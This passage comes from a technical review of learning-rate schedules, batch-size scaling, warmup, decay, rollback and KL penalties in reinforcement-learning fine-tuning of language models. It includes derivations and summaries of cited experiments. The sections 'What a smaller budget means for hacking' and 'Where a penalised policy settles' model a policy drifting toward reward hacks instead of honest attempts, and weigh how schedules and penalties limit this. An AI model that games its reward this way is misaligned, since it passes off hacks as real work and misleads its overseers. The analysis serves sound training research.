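Total movement doesn't explain the collapse either. Over 674 steps, the cosine schedule's learning rates add up to the equivalent of about 380 steps at the peak rate, more than the constant run took before its reward vanished. The constant run may have been so close to a stability limit that a slightly lower rate would have prevented the collapse, or a lack of warmup may have damaged it early. Kazakov and Javat introduced warmup and decay together, so their comparison can't separate their effects.

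It could also have been bad luck. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on MATH with a smaller QuanTA adapter and the cosine schedule, the three random seeds ended at 26.6%, 0.8% and 21.9% accuracy. So one of the three runs failed even under the recommended schedule, although with a different base model.

A lower constant rate of $5.7\times10^{-6}$ would have been a useful control, because it matches the average of the cosine schedule, which is 57% of its peak. Training-inference mismatch is another possible cause. Kazakov and Javat generated responses with vLLM and used bf16 for both generation and training, as did several of the runs described earlier that collapsed.

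### Why larger batches allow higher rates

Under Adam, the effect of the learning rate $\eta$ depends on the batch size. For one weight, let $g$ be the true gradient and $\sigma$ the noise from a single response. With $B$ responses per update, the noise in the gradient estimate is about $\sigma/\sqrt{B}$. If noise dominates, Adam divides the estimate by roughly this amount, so each update moves the weight by about $\eta g\sqrt{B}/\sigma$ in the useful direction and by an amount proportional to $\eta$ in a random direction.

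A run that uses $N$ responses in total has $N/B$ updates. As with directed and random drift, useful movement grows with the number of updates and random movement with its square root:

$$\text{useful} \approx \frac{N}{B}\cdot\frac{\eta g\sqrt{B}}{\sigma} = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{B}}\cdot\frac{Ng}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{random} \propto \eta\sqrt{\frac{N}{B}} = \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{B}}\cdot\sqrt{N}.$$

Both depend on the learning rate and batch size only through $\eta/\sqrt{B}$. Quadrupling the batch at a fixed learning rate has the same effect per response as halving the rate at a fixed batch size. Larger batches make training steadier but slower per response, unless the learning rate rises in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

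The number of steps matters because $g$ shrinks as the policy learns, so the later steps of a long run at a constant rate add mostly random movement.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, tested the square-root rule with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They sampled eight responses per prompt and varied the number of prompts per update from 64 to 4,096, with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ at 128 prompts. Between 64 and 1,024 prompts, accuracy after a given number of responses was nearly the same at every batch size, and the gradient estimate shrank almost as fast as pure noise would as the batch grew. At 2,048 and 4,096 prompts the learning curves no longer matched, and at the largest sizes the gradient estimate shrank more slowly, as expected when noise stops dominating.

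When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts without raising the learning rate, the policy needed 67% more responses to reach the same accuracy, compared with the 41% the calculation predicts. Their measurements were too coarse to give an exact figure, but they clearly show that the larger batch needed more responses. They also found that learning depends on the total number of responses per batch, rather than how they are split among prompts. Using 128 prompts with 8 responses each gave about the same learning curve as 64 prompts with 16.

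Mukherjee and colleagues measured near-zero similarity between successive gradients and attribute it to the changing policy and data, but dominant noise would also produce this. Li and colleagues found that a larger batch shrinks the gradient. This supports the noise explanation, because a larger batch wouldn't have that effect if the policy's changes were the main cause.

### How far the batch-size argument goes

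In *Lecture 4* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes larger batches as one of the easiest ways to stabilise training. He notes that PPO doesn't follow a simple scaling rule because clipping ties the batch size to the effective step size. Li and colleagues avoided this complication by taking one optimiser step per batch.

The two effects are hard to separate in *RLEP* (2025). It starts with 512 samples split into mini-batches of 32, which gives 16 updates per round of sampling. Doubling the mini-batch size to 64 made training much more stable. The smaller mini-batches gave faster early progress, but the larger ones led to higher final accuracy. The change reduced the noise in each update, but it also halved the number of updates made on increasingly old responses, so the gain can't be attributed to lower noise alone.

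*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* reports stable training even with a batch size of one, so small batches aren't inherently unstable. The method averages Adam's squared gradients over more updates when batches are smaller, so that the average always covers the same amount of text. The experiments used ordinary language-model training, where the model doesn't generate its own data, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

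The nominal batch size can also overstate how much signal an update contains. If a policy solves each problem 95% of the time, all eight responses to a prompt are correct in 66% of groups ($0.95^8$). On average, fewer than three of the eight prompts in one of Kazakov and Javat's batches would then provide any signal about correctness, while Adam's steps would stay nearly as large. This could explain why their run with a constant learning rate became unstable only after it had been going well, but they didn't report how many groups had mixed results.

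### What counts as a high rate

A learning rate that suits an adapter may be far too high for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, though the best ratio may be closer to 15 in runs of under about 100 steps. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work, uses the tenfold ratio. In 500 steps of training a 3-billion-parameter model, LoRA at $10^{-5}$ and full fine-tuning at $10^{-6}$ produced matching reward curves.

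LoRA also makes the effective learning rate rise during training, even when the set rate is constant. The matrix $B$ starts at zero, so early changes to $A$ have almost no effect on the model. As $B$ grows, the same changes to $A$ have a larger effect. Thinking Machines Lab describes this as an implicit schedule. It acts as a warmup, which may help explain why the lab's runs could do without an explicit one. But the effective rate also rises later in the run, when a decay schedule would be lowering it.

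The square-root rule allows a rough comparison between runs. The recipe in *DAPO* uses $10^{-6}$ with 512 responses per update, equivalent to about $3.5\times10^{-7}$ at 64 responses. Kazakov and Javat's $10^{-5}$ was 28 times that. If QuanTA tolerates a tenfold higher rate, as LoRA does, their rate was still nearly three times the equivalent. The comparison extrapolates well below 512 responses, the smallest batch Li and colleagues tested, and involves different models and tasks. Still, a constant rate of about $3.5\times10^{-6}$ seems worth trying before concluding that the schedule was at fault.

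*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) supports this view with a supervised experiment that compares constant and cosine schedules for LoRA training of Qwen3-8B at four learning rates from $10^{-4}$ to $3\times10^{-3}$. The constant schedule helped only when the chosen rate was too low, and it destabilised training at the high end of the range, as would be expected if a constant schedule mainly acts as a higher average rate. Larger models became unstable first at the top rate, so a constant rate that is safe for one model may be too high for a larger one.

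A learning rate that is too high can also do damage without causing a collapse. Kazakov and Javat list a single rate, $10^{-5}$, for their mathematics runs and describe their main settings as constant across runs. If full fine-tuning used this rate too, it was about ten times higher than usual for that method. The fully fine-tuned model scored 77.3% on DeepMath-Hard, a set of 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems, which was close to LoRA's results. But it scored 1.35% on AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, compared with 10–11% for the adapters. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to the structure of the updates, but an excessive learning rate is another plausible cause. The AIME comparison used one model per method and 60 problems.

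### A failure that the cosine schedule didn't prevent

Kazakov and Javat also trained LoRA adapters of different ranks on DeepMath-Hard, all with the cosine schedule and a peak rate of $10^{-5}$. At a batch size of 64, every rank from 1 to 64 reached between 73% and 79% accuracy. Rank 128 reached 4.7% and rank 256 only 2.3%. Larger batches made things worse:

| Adapter | Batch 64, 674 steps | Batch 128, 337 steps | Batch 256, 168 steps |
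|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 78.1% | 64.0% | 20.3% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 73.1% | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 4.7% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| DoRA, rank 16 | 84.0% | 67.6% | 22.5% |
| QuanTA | 84.0% | 72.2% | 65.8% |

DoRA, a variant of LoRA that trains the size and direction of the weights separately, reached 75.0% at rank 64, the highest rank tested. A second random seed gave almost the same results for LoRA at rank 64: 73.8%, 8.6% and 4.2%.

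These results don't show that large batches are unstable. Kazakov and Javat made one pass through the data at every batch size, so quadrupling the batch cut the number of steps to a quarter. They also left the learning rate unchanged, although by the square-root rule it should have doubled to $2\times10^{-5}$. At a batch size of 256, LoRA at rank 8 and DoRA were still improving when training ended. All these runs used the cosine schedule, and neither report tested whether a constant rate is stable with large batches.

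Too few steps can't explain why rank 64 did so much worse than rank 8 at the larger batch sizes. The factor $1/r$ in the LoRA formula should keep early learning about equally fast at every rank. Thinking Machines Lab observed this, and found that the best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. It also trained the same base model on the wider DeepMath set, where different ranks gave nearly identical results at their best learning rates. Rank alone therefore probably isn't the cause. The rank limit may depend on the fixed learning rate, the very hard problems, uncorrected mismatch or some combination.

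Sampling 16 responses per prompt instead of 8 didn't solve the problem either, raising accuracy at rank 256 to only 6.6%. Kazakov and Javat also counted how many independent directions the updates effectively used. The failed rank-256 adapter used about 18 and the working rank-64 adapter about 14, so a shortage of directions doesn't explain the failure.

At a batch size of 256, the LoRA runs at rank 64 and above stayed near zero throughout. Unlike the constant-rate run, which learned and then collapsed, they never started learning, so lowering the rate late in training couldn't have helped them.

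### Settings in published runs

Most recent recipes that report a full set of values use settings far from Kazakov and Javat's. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) follows *DAPO* except where noted. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies similar settings to a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model.

| Run | Learning rate | Responses per round of sampling | KL penalty |
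|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | $10^{-6}$, constant after 20 rounds of warmup | 8,192 | None |
| *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* | $10^{-6}$, constant after 20 rounds of warmup | 8,192 | None, as in *DAPO* |
| *Interaction-as-a-Judge* | $10^{-6}$, constant after 5 updates of warmup | 3,072 | None |
| Kazakov and Javat | Peak of $10^{-5}$, 10% warmup, cosine decay to 15% | 64 | None |

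The first two recipes sample the same number of responses, but *DAPO* uses 512 per update and the later recipe uses 2,048. Under the square-root rule, keeping the same learning rate with four times as many responses per update is equivalent to halving the rate. Kazakov and Javat's constant-rate run had used about 18,000 responses by step 280, slightly more than *DAPO* samples in two rounds.

These recipes are weak evidence that a constant rate is the best choice, because publications mostly describe runs that worked. Some of the runs were also short, such as the *Interaction-as-a-Judge* run, which lasted only 35 steps. In *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026), two runs with a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 1,152 responses per iteration were still warming up at the last evaluation, after 30 iterations, when the rate was $8.7\times10^{-6}$. Runs this short can't show whether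 the peak rate would be safe for hundreds of steps.

Some very large runs also used moderately sized batches. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 10,400 steps with 32 questions and 16 responses to each, or 512 responses per step, according to Thinking Machines Lab. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes ScaleRL, a recipe with 768 responses per batch and no KL penalty. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. The initial comparisons were limited to about 4,000 GPU-hours because some alternatives became unstable beyond that, so a short stable trial doesn't guarantee a stable long run. In one of those comparisons, calculating the model's final outputs in 32-bit precision raised the estimated performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The higher precision reduces training-inference mismatch, which a learning-rate schedule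 doesn't address directly.

Older recipes for training on human preferences typically included a KL penalty. Lambert's typical PPO settings are a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$, 256 to 1,024 prompts per batch, and a KL coefficient of 0.01 to 0.1. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) uses a higher rate, $10^{-5}$, with batches of 512 and a coefficient of 0.1. It trains for up to 16 passes through the data and keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score. Choosing a checkpoint this way protects the final model from a late collapse under any schedule, as long as the validation score measures the intended quality.

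A low constant rate doesn't guarantee stability either, since Zhang and colleagues' run on Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed at $10^{-6}$.

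## Warmup and learning-rate decay

Developers often use warmup and decay together, as Kazakov and Javat did after their constant-rate run collapsed. Warmup keeps the first updates small, when the optimiser has few gradients to average. Decay shrinks the later updates, which reduces their noise and limits how far the policy can move in total.

### What warmup does

On Adam's first update, a weight moves by the full learning rate $\eta$ even if its gradient was pure noise. Over later updates, random gradients partly cancel in Adam's running average. For a weight that receives only noise, the typical step at update $t$ is

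$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1^t}{1-\beta_1^t}},$$

where $\beta_1$ is the share of the old average that Adam keeps at each update, commonly 0.9. This step is $\eta$ at the first update, $0.45\eta$ at the fifth and $0.33\eta$ at the tenth, and it settles at $0.23\eta$. Adam's random steps therefore start out about four times as large as they later become. Raising the learning rate linearly over the first ten updates keeps them at or below a third of the peak rate.

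Warmup may matter little at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, because ten full-sized steps move a weight by only about 0.00001. Thinking Machines Lab used no warmup in its reinforcement learning runs.

Curvature is another reason to start with a low learning rate. In a direction where the reward surface has curvature $h$, a plain gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the optimum by $|1-\eta h|$. The distance shrinks if $\eta h$ is below 2 and grows if it is above. According to the survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), warmup reduces gradient instability and sharpness early in training, which allows a higher peak rate afterwards.

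If the curvature stays too high for the peak rate, warmup only delays instability. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) derives the length of the delay in a simple model of plain gradient descent. The low rates during warmup shrink the distance from the optimum, and the distance then takes time to grow back at the peak rate. By the paper's formula, 100 updates of warmup prevent net growth until about update 1,100 if the peak rate is 5% above the stability limit, but only until about update 290 if it is 25% above. Growth would show up sooner in a noisy run because it would start from the level of the noise. The model describes neither Adam nor reinforcement learning, but it shows that a run can look healthy for hundreds of updates after warmup even when the peak rate is too high.

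No published experiment seems to isolate warmup in reinforcement learning fine-tuning, since the comparisons that include it also add decay. In ordinary language-model training, *Taming Transformer Without Using Learning Rate Warmup* (2025) reports that a 774-million-parameter model trained with a modified version of Adam remained stable for 100,000 steps without warmup and reached a similar validation loss. Warmup is thus one of several ways to restrain early updates. It slows training only slightly, since a linear warmup over 20 updates gives up about 10 full-rate updates' worth of movement.

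### Linear and cosine decay

For a run of $T$ updates with a peak rate of $\eta_{\max}$, linear decay to zero sets

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{t}{T}\Big),$$

and cosine decay to a minimum rate $\eta_{\min}$ sets

$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\Big).$$

If the run starts with $w$ warmup updates, $t-w$ replaces $t$ and $T-w$ replaces $T$. Another common schedule, warmup-stable-decay, holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end.

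All these formulas require the length of the run in advance, but developers usually stop reinforcement learning when a quality measure levels off, and they can't predict when that will be. This is the best argument in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) for a constant rate after a short warmup. The guide also argues that a rate of $10^{-6}$ is already so low that decay would make the updates too small to register. This is less convincing, since most training software accumulates small steps in a high-precision copy of the weights.

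The table compares schedules of equal length, ignoring warmup. The last two columns give each total as a fraction of its value for a run held at the peak learning rate.

| Schedule | Rate 30% of the way through | Sum of the rates | Sum of the squared rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% of peak | 1 | 1 |
| Constant at half the rate | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Linear to zero | 70% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
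| Cosine to zero | 79% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Cosine to 10% of peak | 81% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Constant for 80% of the run, then linear to zero | 100% | 0.90 | 0.87 |

### Less noise or less movement

The sum of the learning rates over a run limits how far the policy can move in a steady direction. Linear decay to zero halves this sum compared with holding the rate constant. Because KL from the starting policy grows roughly with the square of the distance, the KL due to steady movement falls to a quarter. The KL due to random steps depends instead on the sum of the squared rates, which linear decay cuts to a third.

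A constant run at half the peak rate allows the same steady movement as linear decay but accumulates less random movement, 0.25 against 0.33. No schedule with the same summed learning rate accumulates less than a constant one. Decay helps where the reward pulls the policy back after a random step, because only recent noise then affects the final policy, and decay makes that noise small. In flat directions, which may include abilities that the training tasks don't use, all the random steps remain, so decay has no advantage over a lower constant rate with the same total.

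Experiments on schedules usually mix the two effects. *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026) compared constant and cosine schedules in 16 pairs of pretraining runs, and the cosine run had the lower held-out loss in every pair. The paper notes that the choice of schedule also changes the accumulated movement of the weights. The cosine runs also had 2,000 updates of warmup, while the constant runs began at their peak rate.

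Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, provide a case from reinforcement learning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to operate simple web pages, starting from a supervised version that completed 49.1% of 55 test episodes. At constant rates the results were:

| Constant learning rate | Success after GRPO |
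|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 52.7% |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 49.1% |
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 33.3% |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0% |

When Gan and colleagues added warmup and cosine decay, runs at moderate rates dipped and then recovered instead of collapsing, while the gain at the lowest rate was within the margin of error. The dip and recovery fit the noise explanation better than the explanation that the weights moved less in total, because moving less doesn't repair damage that has already happened. Less total movement could still explain why there was no lasting damage, since a cosine schedule that starts from $10^{-5}$ averages about $5\times10^{-6}$, a constant rate that did no harm.

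No schedule made the agent credibly better than the supervised model. Gan and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, on which sampling offered little to learn from. The supervised model succeeded 49% of the time when it always took its most likely action, but only 32–38% of the time when it sampled its actions. On ten other tasks, where sampling did better, the best configuration of the same method raised success from 20% to 42%.

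### Decay timed by response length

Zhang and colleagues report the most detailed evidence that lowering the learning rate can prevent a collapse. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, using 64 prompts per update, 16 responses per prompt, one optimiser step per batch and no KL penalty. At a constant learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the 4B run collapsed near step 300. A constant $10^{-7}$ suppressed the training-inference mismatch for much longer but slowed early learning. The slower run showed a sudden surge around step 1,500, whereas the faster run had climbed evenly until it failed, so the two runs differed in more than speed.

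These results suggest starting at the high learning rate and lowering it before the collapse begins, which requires a way to predict the collapse. The number of passes through the data was a poor predictor. Training on a quarter of the problems collapsed somewhat later than training on all of them, and with only 2.5% of the problems (325), the model was still improving after 300 steps, or roughly 60 passes.

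Response length was an earlier signal. The average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 within a few steps, around step 110 on the 4B model and step 90 on the 8B model. Zhang and colleagues' scheduler halves the learning rate at a fixed interval until it reaches 10% of its initial value. They recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which response length surges. With an interval of 204 steps, for example, an initial rate of $10^{-6}$ halves at steps 204, 408, and 612, then falls to $10^{-7}$ at step 816 and stays there.

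| Model | Halving interval | Interval ÷ surge step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 125 | 1.1 | Stable |
| 4B | 204 | 1.9 | Stable, slightly better accuracy |
| 4B | 250 | 2.3 | Stable for longer than the constant rate, then collapsed |
| 8B | 100 | 1.1 | No serious loss of accuracy |
| 8B | 160 | 1.8 | Best accuracy |
| 8B | 204 | 2.3 | Accuracy on AIME 2024 declined |

An interval of 2.3 times the surge step failed on both models, while intervals of 1.1 and about 1.8 times worked on both. These results support starting the decay well before twice the surge step, but they don't establish 1.8 as the exact factor. The failed 4B run halved its learning rate at step 250, before the constant-rate run collapsed, but still failed later. Each result appears to come from a single run, so the boundary between safe and unsafe intervals could shift with the random seed.

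Zhang and colleagues also combined the scheduler with other remedies. On the 4B model, most of the importance-sampling corrections they tried on their own delayed collapse but made it more complete. Only truncating the token-level weights, at a limit of 2, prevented it. Adding the scheduler stabilised training with token-level masking, which had failed alone. With truncation, it further raised validation accuracy and reduced the spikes in mismatch. With the same interval, the scheduler also stabilised FP16 training, which otherwise collapsed.

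The scheduler may have helped by reducing the size of individual steps as well as by limiting total movement. In their first write-up, from December 2025, the constant run's accuracy dropped around steps 350 to 400, while a run with decay still had low mismatch near step 3,000. If the decayed run followed the later paper's schedule with an interval of 204, its learning rates up to step 3,000 add up to about 600 steps at the peak rate. It would then have passed the constant run's total without failing, which implies that step size matters too. This evidence is only suggestive because the write-up may have used a different schedule.

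The experiments cover only one model family and one type of task, and Zhang and colleagues derived their rule from the same two models they tested it on. The rule also depends on a surge in response length, which may not occur on tasks with short answers. Zhang and colleagues argue against ordinary schedules without testing one. A linear decay over 600 steps would also have halved the learning rate by step 300 and might have worked as well.

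### Setting the rate from the gradient's noise

If the purpose of decay is to counter noise, a scheduler could measure the noise directly. Ignoring bias, the improvement that the smoothness bound guarantees for a plain gradient step is largest at

$$\eta^* = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2+\text{Var}}.$$

The best learning rate is half the rate at which the guarantee vanishes. In the imaginary run that illustrated the bound, it falls from 0.01 early in training to 0.001 late in training.

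Huang, Sheng and Zheng (2025), in *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into a rule for training. They split each batch into smaller parts and compare the gradients. What the parts have in common counts as signal and the disagreement between them as noise. With $N$ prompts per update and a signal-to-noise ratio of SNR per prompt, the rate is

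$$\eta_t = \eta_0\,\frac{N\cdot\text{SNR}}{1+N\cdot\text{SNR}},$$

which they keep between 0.007 and 0.02. (The rates are so high because they used plain gradient steps, not Adam.) Unlike a preset schedule, this rule can also raise the rate again if the gradient becomes more reliable.

The full method, OBLR-PO, combines the adaptive learning rate with a new baseline for computing advantages. The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on DeepMath for up to 285 steps, with 32 prompts per update and a small KL penalty. The table compares OBLR-PO with training that uses the same advantage baseline but a fixed learning rate of 0.01.

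| Benchmark | Fixed rate | Adaptive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K | 85.9% | 87.2% |
| MATH-500 | 71.8% | 72.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 25.7% | 24.6% |

The adaptive rate improved accuracy only slightly, with one more correct answer out of 40 on AMC23 and two more on MATH-500. GRPO and two similar algorithms were at least as accurate with the adaptive rate as without it, and it added almost no computing time.

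The adaptive rates averaged between 0.0102 and 0.0110, slightly above the fixed rate, so a smaller sum of rates can't explain any benefit. But the size of a plain gradient step also depends on the length of the gradient, so equal sums of rates don't guarantee equal distances or equal KL.

It is also unclear how much the learning rate adapted. Huang and colleagues report noise around 14,000 times the signal. With 32 prompts, this makes the fraction in the formula about 0.002. If $\eta_0$ were 0.01, the only fixed rate they list, the formula would keep $\eta_t$ at its lower limit of 0.007 nearly all the time. The averages they report require a much larger $\eta_0$, which they don't state. The runs also don't test whether the rule prevents a late collapse, since they ended after 285 steps.

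### Rolling back and resuming at a lower rate

Learning-rate decay can't recover what a run has already lost, but developers can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue more cautiously. Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Long-MDR* with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 research agent. The agent answers questions by searching the web and inspecting images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use during training. One round of sampling could take more than half an hour, so continuing a stalled run took a lot of time.

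Their method considers a rollback when average entropy has dropped by more than a set amount and the average answer score has barely changed over the same period. Entropy normally falls as a policy becomes more confident, so the second condition prevents a rollback while the agent is still improving. If both conditions hold for several checks in a row, training returns to the last checkpoint before the drop and resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and the learning rate lowered from $2\times10^{-6}$ to $1.5\times10^{-6}$.

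Training resumed from step 20 with a 25% lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus. Entropy eventually recovered, KL from the reference policy grew more slowly than in the original continuation, and validation accuracy was higher. The slower KL growth is expected, because if the policy moves steadily, the learning-rate cut alone would reduce KL to about 56% ($0.75^2$) of what it would otherwise be. The entropy bonus probably contributed more to the recovery in entropy, since it raises entropy directly, but no run changed only one of the two settings. The difference in validation accuracy may also partly reflect the tool budget, since the resumed agent was tested with 75 rounds and earlier tests may have allowed fewer.

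Tai and colleagues restored Adam's running averages along with the weights. Restoring only the weights would restart those averages from zero and bring back the oversized early steps, so the resumed run would need a new warmup.

Overly cautious settings can also slow a healthy run. In *LLMZero* (2026), a language-model agent adjusts the training settings between phases. On one task it lowered the learning rate, doubled the KL penalty, tightened the limit on gradient size and changed two other settings at once, and validation accuracy fell from 70.0% to 67.2%. As with the rollback, the effect of the learning rate can't be separated from that of the other changes.

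### What a smaller budget means for hacking

In the two-behaviour model of reward hacking, each step raises the log-odds of a hack in proportion to the learning rate, so the final share of hacks depends on the sum of the rates. Take a hack that starts at 0.1% and gains 0.05 in log-odds per step at the peak rate:

| Length of run | Final hack share, constant rate | Final hack share, linear decay to zero |
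|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 13% | 1% |
| 200 steps | 96% | 13% |
| 400 steps | Over 99.9% | 96% |

With linear decay to zero, the learning rate averages half its starting value, so a run ends where a constant-rate run of the same length would be halfway through. Decay can keep a hack rare if the run ends soon enough, but so can stopping a constant-rate run early, and both also give legitimate skills less time to develop. A long enough run with decay still gives the hack time to become common.

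The same reasoning applies to overoptimisation of a learned reward model, since the policy's distance from its starting point, $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, also accumulates over training. Suppose true quality peaks at step 200 of a run with a constant learning rate. If distance is proportional to the sum of the learning rates, a linear decay from the same initial rate over 400 steps ends at that peak. A decay over 800 steps passes the peak at about step 234 and ends at twice the peak distance, where Gao and colleagues' formula predicts 61% of the maximum gain.

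Decay does make it easier to stop at a chosen distance. In the 400-step run, the last 100 steps cover only about 6% of the total distance, so any checkpoint from that period is close to the intended end point. A constant run covers the same distance in about 12 steps. But this helps only if developers already know roughly how far the policy can safely move.

Decay could have a larger effect when a hack and a correct answer get the same reward, because the learning rate can then affect which of them the policy settles on. Li, Pandey and Chen found this effect of the learning rate using planted errors, but they didn't test a decay schedule.

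### Forgetting, and a fairer comparison of schedules

If the conflict between the old and new tasks' gradients stays constant, both forgetting of the old task and progress on the new one depend on the learning rate summed over training. In that case, decay reduces forgetting mainly by reducing learning. Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off when they lowered the learning rate in supervised training on a model's own answers.

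Decay can improve the trade-off if the late updates contain little useful signal. Shrinking those updates then barely slows progress on the new task and reduces random movement that could damage old abilities. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), PPO reached high accuracy sooner with the higher of two learning rates, but its accuracy fluctuated more and its entropy fell faster. A schedule that begins high and ends low might therefore combine fast early learning with more stable training later. It would not remove a steady conflict between tasks or stop a hack that still earns extra reward after real progress on the task has levelled off.

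Researchers would have to compare schedules at equal KL from the reference policy, or at equal reward, to find out whether decay does more than limit how far the policy moves. No published study of reinforcement learning fine-tuning appears to have done this. Researchers could train the same model with constant and decaying rates, save checkpoints throughout, and plot true quality and old-task accuracy against KL. If the curves coincided, the schedule would only determine how far along the curve a run ends. If the decayed runs had better quality or less forgetting at the same KL, the reduction in noise would have a benefit beyond limiting movement. The comparison would also need several random seeds, and a constant rate that adds up to the same total over training as the decaying one.

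*LoGRA* (2026) would make such a comparison easier because it chooses the size of each update to meet a KL budget. The budget falls along a cosine curve from 0.0002 to 0.00002 over 300 updates. Since KL grows with the square of the step, this tenfold reduction shortens the steps by a factor of about 3.2. When the measured mismatch between the training and inference engines rises, the method subtracts it from the budget but never cuts the budget by more than half, so a step shortens by at most 29%. Two schedules with the same KL budgets could still end at different distances from the reference policy, depending on how much their updates cancel out, so researchers would need to measure KL over the whole run.

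## KL penalties, reference resets and gradient regularisation

A learning-rate schedule limits how far a policy moves only because the run ends or the steps become tiny. A KL penalty lowers the training objective as the policy moves away from the reference policy, so the policy can settle where the penalty balances the reward, even if training continues at a constant learning rate.

### Where a penalised policy settles

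For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

To find its optimum, define the distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. With this in place of $r$, the objective becomes

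$$\beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. For a hack $H$ and an honest attempt $G$, this means

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(H)}{\pi^*(G)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(H)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(G)} + \frac{r_H - r_G}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the hack has a probability of 0.1% under the reference policy and earns 0.5 more reward than honest work. At β = 0.1, its log-odds rise by 5, from −6.9 to −1.9, and its probability settles at 13%. Halving the penalty coefficient to β = 0.05 doubles the rise to 10, and the probability settles at 96%.

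The learning rate determines how fast the policy gets there. Under natural policy gradient, each step closes a fraction $\eta\beta$ of the remaining gap in log-odds. The table uses $\eta = 0.1$ so that the first step adds 0.05, as in the earlier example without a penalty.

| Step | No penalty | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 138 | 50% | 13% | 4% |
| 276 | 99.9% | 64% | 10% |
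| 552 | Over 99.9% | 92% | 13% |
| Eventually | 100% | 96% | 13% |

At half the learning rate, every row except the last takes about twice as many steps. The last row stays the same.

If a hack and a correct answer earn equal rewards, the optimal policy gives them the same relative odds as the reference model does, whatever the value of β. The KL penalty therefore can't remove such a hack, but it opposes the drift towards shared wrong answers that Li, Pandey and Chen saw at high learning rates.

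Many published values of β are too small to limit behaviour that earns reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.001, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of a rewarded response by $e^{1000}$. A small penalty can still matter where the reward is flat, because it steadily pulls the policy back towards the reference and keeps random steps from accumulating.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

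Training software estimates the KL from sampled responses. With $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for a sampled token, the two common estimators are

$$\text{K1} = -\log\rho, \qquad \text{K3} = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

Both estimators average to KL(policy ‖ reference), but K3 usually varies less between samples. Developers either subtract the estimate from the reward, as in early work on training from human preferences, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as in GRPO.

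*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that a KL estimator with the right average can still produce the wrong gradient. Changing the policy shifts the average estimate because it changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response is sampled. A penalty in the loss captures only the first effect, and a penalty in the reward captures only the second.

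The earlier two-answer example illustrates the problem. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy being trained has moved to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

| Estimator | Penalty on A | Penalty on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| K3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

Subtracting K1 from the reward gives A a lower reward than B, which pulls the policy back towards 50–50. Subtracting K3 penalises B far more than A, because the policy has become less likely to produce B, and this pushes the policy even further from the reference.

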